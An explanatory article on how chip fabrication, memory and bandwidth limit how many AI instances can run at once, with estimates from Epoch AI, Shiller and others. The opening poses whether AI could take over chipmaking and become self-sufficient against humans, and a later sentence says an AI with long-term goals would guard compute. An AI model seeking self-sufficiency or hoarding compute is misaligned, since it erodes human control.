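# How Chip Supply and Fabrication Capacity Limit the Number of AI Systems

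## AI populations and the hardware they run on

An AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the processors that do arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, and the developer can then run the model repeatedly, which engineers call inference. The weights must be in fast memory beside a processor for the model to answer a question, and each answer uses some of that memory and some of the processor's time. The stock of suitable chips therefore limits how many AI systems can run at once, and the output of chip plants determines how fast that limit can rise.

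According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, one company, TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get.

How many AI systems could a given stock of chips run, and is memory or processing speed the first limit? Which components limit chip production, how long does a new plant take to build, and how fast can the world's stock of chips grow? Could AI systems take over chipmaking, to the point of becoming a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep making more copies if every human were gone? What could a small plant outside the existing supply chain produce, and would that shift the balance of power between people and AI? Answering these questions requires a way to count AI systems, which is less obvious than counting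 people.

### What to count

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) open *How to Count AIs* with a story that goes roughly like this. In 2030, a home assistant is given the job of speeding up a slow internet connection, and it starts seventeen copies of itself to share the work. They ask how many AIs the story contains. The answer could be one, because the copies all began identical, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. The count matters legally because a court needs to know which AI did the damage. They argue that a court is looking for an actor with stable goals, and that neither models nor instances reliably fit that description.

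The number of AI systems that a given chip supply can support depends on what counts as one system. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out a useful taxonomy by the philosopher David Chalmers. A model is the abstract function defined by an architecture and its weights. A physical instance is a particular piece of hardware running the model over some period. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in a single conversation, regardless of which hardware runs it. Hardware is a poor unit for counting AIs, since one conversation can move between chips in different places and one group of chips can handle many conversations at once. Models are also a poor unit, because doubling the world's chips adds no new models.

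An *instance*, or copy, is one separately running session of a model with its own context, meaning the text and other material it is currently working from. This is close to Chalmers's virtual instance. If two people chat with the same model at the same time, there are two instances of one model. If one of them then asks for a research job and the model starts ten helpers, there are twelve instances. An *AI population* is the number of instances that run, or could run, at the same time on a given stock of hardware.

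The boundaries between AI instances are somewhat blurry. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) discusses instances that branch and pairs of instances that merge into one built on both. This matters little for hardware purposes, because one can still count the sessions using memory at any moment, regardless of which instances they came from.

How to count AI systems depends on the purpose of the count. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) asks how many AI systems might come to matter morally or socially. He notes that one model on one cluster of chips might provide the conversations for a hundred virtual friends, and he counts a hundred because that is what users would see. But if only ten of the hundred users are chatting at a given time, the cluster needs room for about ten active instances.

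Counting work instead of sessions gives different numbers again. A *digital worker* is a unit of AI output equal to one human's working day, on tasks that the AI can do. An instance that does a programmer's day of work every hour, around the clock, counts as 24 digital workers, while one that needs three days for the same work counts as a third of one. The results depend heavily on the conversion method. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* reports that the older method, which divides the available computing power by that of a human brain, gives a figure around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. Epoch AI also warns against reading such numbers as imminent job losses, since people can do many tasks that current AI systems can't.

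Human-equivalent work is still the most informative measure of economic effects. *Counting AGIs* compares AI systems with the United States workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. A hundred million AI systems that each matched the output of an average full-time worker would nearly double that workforce.

### Why copying is cheap and running is not

Human populations grow slowly because people can have children only at a limited rate. Even a very fast-growing country needs a couple of decades to double its population, and each new person takes around twenty years to raise and train. An AI model needs its long and expensive training only once. After that, copying the weights costs about as much as copying any other large file, and each copy has all the skills of the original from the start.

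Each running copy of an AI occupies hardware, which keeps AI populations from doubling in minutes, as they otherwise could. The researcher Carl Shulman says in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* that if an AI worker can substitute for a human, then twice as many computers can run two such workers. Arbel and colleagues base much of their legal proposal on the same fact. An AI can copy itself freely, but it cannot run without compute (computing power), so any AI with long-term goals would have reason to guard compute.

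As an exercise, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that all of the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, were serving a single model, Kimi K2.6, in racks of 72 connected chips. That comes to about 47,000 racks, and so about 47,000 running copies if each rack holds one copy of the model's weights. Kimi K2.6 is an open model, meaning that its weights are available to download, so anyone with enough disk space could make another copy, but there would be no rack to run it on.

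Once the hardware is in place, an AI population can quickly reach the limit set by that hardware. After that, it grows only as fast as people add chips or find ways to fit more instances on each chip. The population can drop to zero in a power cut and recover the next day, because the weights remain on disk. However many instances are running, they speed up further growth only if they help make chips or improve the software.

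The hardware one instance needs varies greatly with the model. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million concurrent agents on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models.

Shiller doubts that the ceiling will matter much. He expects enough compute for most of the uses people will want, and thinks interest, comfort and perceived need will limit the number of digital minds instead. He also points out that industry has met the demand for processors over the past half-century. His argument seems fairly convincing for companions and personal secretaries, since the number of people limits the demand for them. It is weaker for AI systems that do paid work, because Shiller himself thinks that non-social uses may not depend on the number of humans, and the current chip shortage shows that supply can lag behind demand for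 years. Chip supply sets the maximum number of instances that could run, but the actual number also depends on demand, prices and electricity.

### From a chip design to a running instance

The supply chain is easiest to follow with one chip, the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

Nvidia's engineers specify what the chip should do, work out the circuit logic and use software to translate it into a physical layout. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the policy institute IAPS. The engineers design for a particular *process node*, a generation of manufacturing technology. Newer nodes, such as the 3 nm process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, fit more transistors into the same area, and each transistor uses less energy.

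Nvidia sends the chip's layout to TSMC, which manufactures the chip in *fabs*, or semiconductor fabrication plants. A fab starts with *wafers*, polished discs of very pure silicon, typically 300 mm across, and the industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers started per month. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine a pattern onto it through a mask, and etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, continuing through hundreds of steps until the wafer holds many copies of the circuit. The finest patterns require *EUV lithography*, which prints with extreme-ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, which can weigh 165 tons each.

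Manufacturers cut the wafer into processor dies, the bare rectangles of silicon that do the arithmetic. Contamination and other faults ruin some of them, and the share that work is the *yield*. If 45 of a wafer's 60 dies pass their tests, the yield is 75%.

A processor die is of little use for AI without fast memory. *High-bandwidth memory*, or HBM, consists of vertical stacks of memory dies that sit right beside the processor, hold the model and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Nvidia's B300, a more recent chip than the H100, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

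The next step, *advanced packaging*, joins the processor and memory on one base. TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the dies side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. An H100 package holds one processor die and six HBM stacks, though common versions use only five.

Manufacturers then build the packaged chips into servers, which go into racks. A data centre supplies the racks with power, cooling and network connections. The campus that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. The company that runs a model often doesn't own the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they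 use and rent the rest from cloud providers.

To run an instance, the operator loads the model's weights into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). When a request arrives, the model processes it and generates an answer one *token* at a time (a token is about three quarters of an English word). The record of the instance's context stays in memory while the instance is active.

Other AI chip designers, including Amazon and AMD, follow nearly the same route. Google designs its chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom, which handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Huawei is the main exception, because US export controls pushed it towards a separate manufacturing chain. Outside that chain, almost every AI chip depends on the same five companies: TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers.

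### Stock and flow

Chips differ too much in computing power to be counted one for one, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents* (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for an H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two thirds of one, so the million Trainium2 chips planned for New Carlisle count as a little under 700,000 H100e.

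This measures rated arithmetic speed, so it can mislead about how many AI instances fit on the hardware. A Trainium2 has about as much memory as an H100 but counts for only two thirds as much. The two quantities can also grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

The *stock* of chips is all the chips that exist at a given moment, and it determines how many AIs can run at that moment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the stock was more than 15 million H100e in early 2026. This slightly overstates the amount of working hardware, since Epoch AI counts chips on delivery, when they may not yet be installed, and doesn't subtract chips that have gone out of service. Not all of the stock runs AI for users, either. In 2025, OpenAI used about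 half of its compute for inference and half for research and training. Chips used for research could in principle run more instances instead, but that would slow progress on the next model.

The *flow* is the capacity that new chips add each quarter or year, and it determines how fast the ceiling on the number of AI systems can rise. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 they grew roughly sixfold.

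When annual shipments grow this fast, most of the total capacity is new. If shipments had always multiplied by *g* each year, the most recent year would account for 1 − 1/*g* of all capacity ever shipped. For *g* = 2.5 that is 60%, and the last two years together would account for 84%. Growth hasn't been that steady, so these figures are simplified, but they show how sensitive the ceiling is to future fab output. If output stopped growing and stayed at the past year's total, total capacity would still rise by 60% in the following year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third. If output stopped, existing instances could keep running, and the ceiling would fall only as the chips wore out. AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact lifespan is disputed.

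## Turning computing power into a number of AI systems

Most estimates of an AI population come from one division:

population = computing power available ÷ computing power needed per AI

The number of AIs that can run at once is the available computing power divided by the computing power each AI needs. Both are usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. For example, a cluster that delivers 10²¹ FLOP/s can run ten million AIs that each need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. People disagree about which figures to use. The available computing power could be that of one training cluster, the chips a company sets aside for serving users, or every AI chip in the world, and chips in use often reach only a fraction of their rated speed. The requirement per AI could be based on the human brain, the size of a model, or the amount of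 text a model needs to produce to finish a job.

### The chips available

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s (20 million H100e) had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million H100e were operational at that point if buyers take one quarter to install their chips, or about 12 million if they take two. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so 16 million H100e have a combined rated speed of about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP/s.

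OpenAI's share is the best documented. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) spreads each year's added power over the mix of Nvidia chips sold around that time and estimates a total of 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It also divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices, which gives 1.64 million.

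The Anthropic figure is less certain. It rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI is not a neutral source on a competitor. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, which seems low if it had three quarters of OpenAI's power. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or that it pays less because it uses more of Amazon's and Google's own chips.

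| Developer | AI compute at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e |
| Anthropic | Over 1 million H100e |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million H100e |
| Google DeepMind | Probably a little under half of Google's 4 million operational H100e |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Perhaps half of the 2.3 million H100e that Meta owned |
| World, operational | About 16 million H100e |

OpenAI therefore used only 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute, and Epoch AI thinks all five developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs smaller developers' models, open models, image and video generators, and recommender systems such as the one that picks posts for an Instagram feed. An estimate of the number of AI systems worldwide would be about nine times an estimate for OpenAI alone, even if both assumed the same amount of compute per AI.

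### Dividing by a human brain

Before there were language models to measure, the human brain was the obvious benchmark for how much computing power a human-level AI would need. Shiller uses a figure from Joe Carlsmith, who surveyed the available methods in 2020 and settled on about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. One method counts an operation each time a connection between neurons could fire. Another estimates the computation needed to simulate the brain's cells accurately. If all the chips operating at the end of 2025 ran at full rated speed, they could run about 32 million brain-equivalents at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

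Shiller suspects that the whole brain is too large a unit of comparison. The cerebellum contains a large fraction of our neurons but contributes little to what we would call a mind, and people born with only one cerebral hemisphere can function normally. He suggests that 10¹⁴ or 10¹³ FLOP/s might be enough, which would multiply the estimated number of AI systems by ten or a hundred.

The larger problem is that there is no particular reason an AI would need the same amount of computation as a brain. Carlsmith estimated how much would be enough given the right software, and he warned that such software might be very hard to create. Actual models could need far less for some tasks and far more for others. The brain figure is still a useful rough check because it doesn't depend on the design of any current model, but it's weak evidence about how many copies of a specific model the world could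 run.

### Reusing the training cluster

Training a large model takes so much computation that a developer who has just finished has enough hardware to run many copies of it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing power used to train it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

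Suppose that training an AI system takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. One copy then uses about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so the computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. The number of copies the training cluster can run at once depends on how long training took. If training took a year, the cluster can run about 300 million copies. If it took only 100 days, the cluster must be faster and can run more than a billion.

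Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, applied similar reasoning to GPT-4. He took a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, which implies a cluster performing about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. He estimated that the model needed about 10¹² operations per token, so the cluster could produce three million tokens per second. Counting ten tokens per second as one copy, he got 300,000 copies.

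He expected the number to grow with later models because of how developers scale up training. A standard recipe uses about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter (a number in the weights file). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with *N* parameters needs about 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² operations to train, but only about 2*N* to produce each token afterwards. If a developer uses 100 times as much compute for training, the model gets ten times as many parameters. Assuming that training takes equally long, the cluster is 100 times faster. Each copy needs ten times as much compute per token, so the cluster can run ten times as many copies.

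Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more aggressive assumption in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He noted that GPT-4 had become cheaper to use than GPT-3 was at its release, and inferred that better algorithms might keep the cost per token roughly constant as models improved. The number of AI systems would then grow in proportion to training compute instead of its square root.

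This makes a big difference over a few model generations. Take a future training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations over 100 days, which implies about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. If the model's size follows the standard recipe, the cluster can run about 28 million copies at ten tokens per second. If each token still costs as much as one from GPT-4, the answer is about 2.3 billion. (The brain benchmark gives 23 million, but its closeness to the lower figure is probably a coincidence.)

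Both versions probably overstate how many copies the training cluster could run, because they use the speed that chips reach during training. Chips are usually slower when generating text because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips reach only 5 to 30% of their rated speed during inference.

The rule's estimate of the total population will probably be too low within months, though, because a finished model can also run on chips outside the cluster that trained it. If an AI can do any remote job, its developer can earn revenue by running it on rented chips, and so can outbid almost anyone who wants those chips for something else. Two companies with such AIs would bid against each other, but the chips would run AIs whichever company won. If the weights leaked or the developer published them, people with their own hardware could run copies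 too.

This might take a while, because a government that feared theft could insist on keeping the model on its own machines, and cloud companies might refuse to rent to a rival. But recent evidence suggests that chips are more likely to change hands. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI also sketches a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow theirs a third faster than the world total. They would then hold about 80% after five years.

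### Counting tokens

Companies now serve language models to hundreds of millions of people, so researchers can estimate how many tokens a company's chips produce in a day and divide by the number needed to match one person's working day. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI in October 2025, using GPT-5.

Epoch AI first estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e in total and used about 44% of it, or 480,000 H100e, for inference. At full rated speed, this hardware would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations per day. Chips run much slower than that in practice, so Epoch AI used a figure of around 10²⁵, about 12% of the maximum.

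Epoch AI then guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, a token requires 100 to 600 billion operations, and OpenAI's chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens per day.

Epoch AI then checked this estimate against usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and extending the growth trend gave about 4 billion a day by September. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface might add another quarter, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Combining the hardware and usage estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day, so the figure is at least plausible for a company of OpenAI's size.

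Converting tokens into workers is harder, because counting only what people say or write would miss most of their thinking. Epoch AI therefore used an estimated thinking speed of 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, but only if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought.

The other conversion uses software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled human. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour working day therefore takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million people.

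Epoch AI gave weight to both conversions because the number of AI tokens equivalent to a given amount of human thought varies with the task. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. The combined estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Epoch AI also calculated a figure based on the human brain. If OpenAI's chips perform 10²⁵ operations a day and a brain performs 10¹⁵ a second, the chips could run about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI describes the gap between this figure and 7 million as a factor of 500, which seems to be a mistake, since 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. The real gap is arguably smaller, because a simulated brain running around the clock would work three eight-hour shifts a day. Counting the 116,000 brains as about 350,000 digital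 workers reduces the gap to a factor of 20, which is well within Epoch AI's own uncertainty.

Seven million workers is small compared with a world workforce of billions, but large compared with the workforce of the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that these developers employ around 10,000 people, many of whom aren't researchers. If AI systems could do that kind of work, they would outnumber the people doing it now by 40 to one even at the lower end of the interval.

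The newer chip data raises the central figure somewhat. If OpenAI still devoted 44% of its compute to inference at the end of 2025, its 1.74 million H100e would support about 11 million digital workers at the same efficiency. Running the same model on all 16 million operational H100e in the world, with nothing left for training or other uses, would support about 230 million.

### From prices to workers

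The blogger caseymilkweed reaches a similar range with much less data in *Compute as People*. In METR's study, about $80 spent on AI models, at the prices developers charge, bought work that would have taken people 13 hours, or roughly $6 per human hour. Renting an H100 on Amazon's cloud cost about twice that per hour, so half an hour on an H100 replaced an hour of expert labour on the tasks that models could already do.

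Nvidia's installed base at the end of 2024 was equivalent to about 4 million H100 chips. Running non-stop, those chips could do 8 million hours of human work every hour. The world has about a billion knowledge workers, so by one estimate the chips could replace only about 1% of them, even if AI could do every white-collar job.

This comparison understates the chips' work, because they run 24 hours a day while people work about eight. Adjusted for this difference, 8 million hours of work per hour is equivalent to 24 million full-time workers, or about 2.4% of the total.

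The rental price is more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $2 per H100e-hour in 2024, not $12. At that price, $6 buys three hours on an H100, so a given number of chips would replace only a sixth as many people. But developers' token prices include profit and other costs, so the hardware used to produce $6 of tokens presumably costs less than $6. It's hard to say which effect is bigger without knowing the developers' margins.

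caseymilkweed also projected that the share would rise to 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027, if the cost of inference kept falling by a factor of ten each year. The price of GPT-4-level output did fall from about $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in less than two years. But this is the price of a fixed level of ability. A model that can actually do most white-collar jobs would probably be larger than GPT-4 and use many more tokens per task, and its costs would start from a much higher point.

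### Supply and demand for digital minds

Shiller estimates both how many AI systems people might want and how many the chips could support. He counts "digital minds", systems with enough of five traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in an environment, the capacity to learn, and general intelligence. Many of today's chatbots and coding tools would not clearly qualify, so his count is narrower than a count of all running instances.

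To estimate demand, he considers possible products one at a time, including virtual friends, robot pets, AI employees and simulated people. For each, he guesses when a viable product will appear, how many people might buy it, how quickly they will adopt it, and what fraction of the products would count as minds. He gives a 50% chance, for example, that no viable robot pet ever arrives. A simulation then draws repeatedly from his ranges. The medians for all the products add up to about 5 million digital minds in 2030, 250 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. The high-end total for 2050 is 91 billion, but this assumes that every product reaches its upper limit at once.

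To estimate the supply of computing power, Shiller starts with Nvidia's announced sales of about 3.5 million Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. He takes this to be about 60% of the world's yearly output and gets roughly 10²² FLOP/s of new capacity per year. He then considers five scenarios for chip production and performance per dollar.

| Scenario | Performance per dollar | Production capacity | World total in 2030 (FLOP/s) | World total in 2050 (FLOP/s) |
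| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly conservative | No improvement | No growth | 7.8 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Rather conservative | Doubles twice in 15 years | Triples | 2.7 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Moderate | Doubles four times in about 13 years | Grows tenfold | 6.2 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Rather optimistic | Doubles six times in 15 years | Grows 25-fold | 7.1 × 10²³ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Highly optimistic | Doubles nine times in 16 years | Grows 50-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

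Even if production doesn't grow, the total rises for several years because new chips arrive faster than old ones wear out. He expects it to level off at about seven times yearly output.

The lower scenarios already look too low. The 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counts as sold by the end of 2025 come to about 4 × 10²² FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, half of what the highly conservative scenario reaches in 2030. This comparison is loose because Shiller leaves out chips from earlier years and doesn't settle on one number format. In his moderate scenario, the world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI chips by 2032. Epoch AI expects total AI capital spending, which includes buildings and power equipment as well as chips, to approach that rate in 2026.

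Shiller then estimates the share of compute that will go to digital minds. He admits that his range, from 0.001% to 10% of peak capacity, isn't very principled, and he thinks the share will most likely fall between 0.001% and 0.1%. He bases the compute each mind needs on the human brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and on two open models from Meta, each producing 100 tokens per second. Llama-2 7B needs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. He gives 8 × 10¹⁴ for Llama-3 405B, but his own rule of two operations per parameter per token gives 8 × 10¹³, so his figure is ten times too high.

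In the moderate scenario, with a share of 0.01% to 0.1%, the chips could run between about 60,000 and 400 million digital minds in 2030, and between 3 million and 20 billion in 2050. The low figures are for minds that each need as much computing power as the brain, and the high figures are for minds that each need as much as Llama-2 7B.

Shiller's main comparison supports his view that demand will limit the number of AI minds before compute does. On the small-model benchmark, 0.01% of the world's chips could run 44 million minds in 2030, about nine times the median demand. On the brain benchmark, compute becomes the limit, because the same share would support only 62,000 minds and leave millions of customers without one.

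Shiller's conclusion could still hold, because the share of computing capacity used for these minds isn't fixed, and companies would surely devote more chips to a popular product. Even if each mind needed as much computing power as a brain, meeting the median demand would take less than 1% of the world's capacity in 2030 and about 4% in 2050. These percentages assume that chips run at their rated speeds. If they ran at 12% of those speeds, as Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI implies, the 2050 figure would rise to about a third. But this assumes that every mind is active all the time, and Shiller expects a virtual friend to run for about six hours a week.

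His conclusion fails if each mind needs a lot of computing power and demand is high. Ninety-one billion minds, each needing as much computing power as a brain, would require almost three times the world's total capacity in the moderate scenario for 2050. Most of the large numbers in his estimate come from AI employees, researchers and simulated people.

Experts on the subject seem to expect even faster growth once digital minds exist. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in early 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to assume that developers create the first one by 2040 using machine learning. Respondents estimated how long it would take for all digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare (for being benefited or harmed) as a given number of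 humans. The median estimates were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five years for a billion and ten years for a trillion.

Several respondents gave Karnofsky's reason, that hardware capable of creating the first digital mind would be enough to run many. Others thought available compute would be the main limit. One reply was that a trillion minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need 10²⁷ FLOP/s, which might be available by then if one counts better algorithms as extra chips. This reply depends heavily on better algorithms, because 10²⁷ FLOP/s is about 25,000 times the computing power of the chips the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

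Respondents also disagreed more widely than the medians suggest. Some expected growth to take centuries or thought that digital minds would never reach these thresholds. Even excluding the "never" answers, the mean time to reach the welfare capacity of a billion humans was 89 years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who consider digital minds likely or important. The survey also asked about total welfare capacity, which a small number of very large minds could supply, so its estimates don't translate directly into a number of instances.

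### The assumption that matters most

The table below applies each benchmark to the same chips, the 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025, to show where the differences come from. For benchmarks in FLOP/s, it uses an assumed 12% of the chips' rated speed. It also converts Epoch AI's eight-hour workers into workers who run 24 hours a day.

| What one AI needs | Number running at once |
| --- | --- |
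| A whole brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 4 million |
| Half an H100, from caseymilkweed | 32 million |
| The thinking part of a brain, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 39 million |
| GPT-5's tokens for human work, from Epoch AI | 78 million (4 million to 3 billion) |
| Llama-2 7B at 100 tokens per second, from Shiller | 2.8 billion |

How much hardware one AI needs is by far the most important assumption. Varying it changes the answer by a factor of about 700 on identical hardware. Lengthening the installation delay from three months to six would lower every row by only 25%, and counting the whole world's chips instead of just OpenAI's raises the answer by a factor of nine.

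Some of this spread comes from counting different things. Llama-2 7B can hold a conversation, but 2.8 billion copies of it couldn't do the work of 2.8 billion people. Estimates of useful work depend mainly on how many tokens it takes to match a person's day of work. Epoch AI's calculation uses a range of 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of 33.

This number can change quickly in either direction. If a better method let a model finish the same work with a tenth of the tokens, it would increase the number of digital workers as much as a tenfold increase in the world's chips would, with no new fabs. But developers have been getting better results by letting models think for longer before they answer, which uses more tokens per task. If the first AI systems that can do most human jobs need to think at great length to do them, there could be far fewer of these systems at first than in the estimates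 based on GPT-5.

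## How memory and processing speed limit copies running at once

Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so the number of copies they can run depends on the memory's capacity and speed as well as processor speed.

### Reading the input and writing the answer

A model handles each request in two stages. In *prefill*, it processes all the input tokens in parallel. In *decode*, it writes the answer one token at a time, running again for each one because every token depends on those before it.

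During prefill, the model also builds the *KV cache*, its stored record of the context. Each layer computes numbers called keys and values for every token, and a mechanism called attention uses them to process later tokens. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire context for every new token.

Prefill and decode put very different loads on the hardware. In prefill, the processor can apply each weight it loads from memory to thousands of input tokens. In decode for a single user, it applies each weight to only one token before it has to load the next. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chip designs, puts single-user decoding at one or two operations per byte of data moved. Nvidia's GB200 racks can do about 1,250 operations in the time they take to move one byte, so a single user would leave nearly all of that capacity idle. *LIMINAL*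 (2025), which models decoding on several kinds of chip, similarly finds that with few users, the arithmetic units run at 1% of their capacity or less.

To fetch a model's weights less often, servers decode for many users together, in a *batch*. They fetch the weights once per step and apply them to every conversation in the batch, so each user's share of the fetch shrinks as the batch grows. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to filling many orders with one trip to the warehouse. Batching doesn't reduce KV cache reads per user, because each conversation has its own cache, which the chips must reread for every new token.

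Both tendencies have exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, shows that bandwidth can limit prefill when inputs are very short, because each weight read from memory is used for too few tokens. Arithmetic can limit decode when the batch is very large.

### The formulas

In its May 2026 analysis of inference capacity, Epoch AI assumes that each stage takes as long as the slower of two processes:

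time = max(compute time, data-movement time)

A chip can load the weights for the next layer while it computes the current one, so loading and computation overlap. In many cases, one takes so much longer that the other hardly affects the total time.

Compute time is the number of operations divided by the chips' speed, and for each token:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters + attention operations

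The active parameters are the weights the model uses for a given token. Each one requires one multiplication and one addition. Attention adds 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers operations, where heads are attention units that work in parallel within a layer. A token therefore takes more computation when the context is longer, and the attention computation for a whole input grows with the square of its length.

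Data-movement time is the size of the weights plus the KV caches, divided by the memory bandwidth. For ordinary attention, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the cache for one conversation as:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × context length × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because the model stores both keys and values. Doubling the length of a conversation doubles both the memory its cache takes up and the amount of cache the chips must read for each new token.

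### Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 chips

Epoch AI applied these formulas to Kimi K2.6, a model with 1 trillion weights, about 32 billion of which are active for each token. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes 500 GB. The hardware is a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips with 13.4 TB of high-bandwidth memory, 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth and a rated speed of 720 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, which is slightly longer than the average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

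During prefill, the first stage, arithmetic on the weights takes about 0.7 ms per user at 64 billion operations per token, and attention brings the total to about 1 ms. Moving the weights takes about 0.87 ms (500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s), but the rack does this once for the whole batch. Writing each user's cache adds almost nothing. Arithmetic therefore limits prefill, which takes about *B* milliseconds for a batch of *B* users.

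In decode, the rack reads the weights 1,000 times to write 1,000 tokens, which takes 868 ms however many users there are. Reading each user's cache of about 280 MB for every token adds 0.5 ms per user over the whole answer. Decode for *B* users therefore takes 868 + 0.5*B* ms. The arithmetic takes only 0.3 ms per user, so bandwidth is the limit at every batch size.

Because prefill leaves bandwidth idle and decode leaves arithmetic idle, operators commonly overlap them. In *chunked prefill*, the rack works on the next batch's input while it writes the current batch's answers. Epoch AI gives the time for a full cycle as:

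cycle time ≈ max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) ms

The table below follows from this formula, with the hardware running at its rated speeds.

| Users at once | Time to write 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 s | 667,000 | 130 |
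| 19,000 | 28.5 s | 667,000 | 35 |

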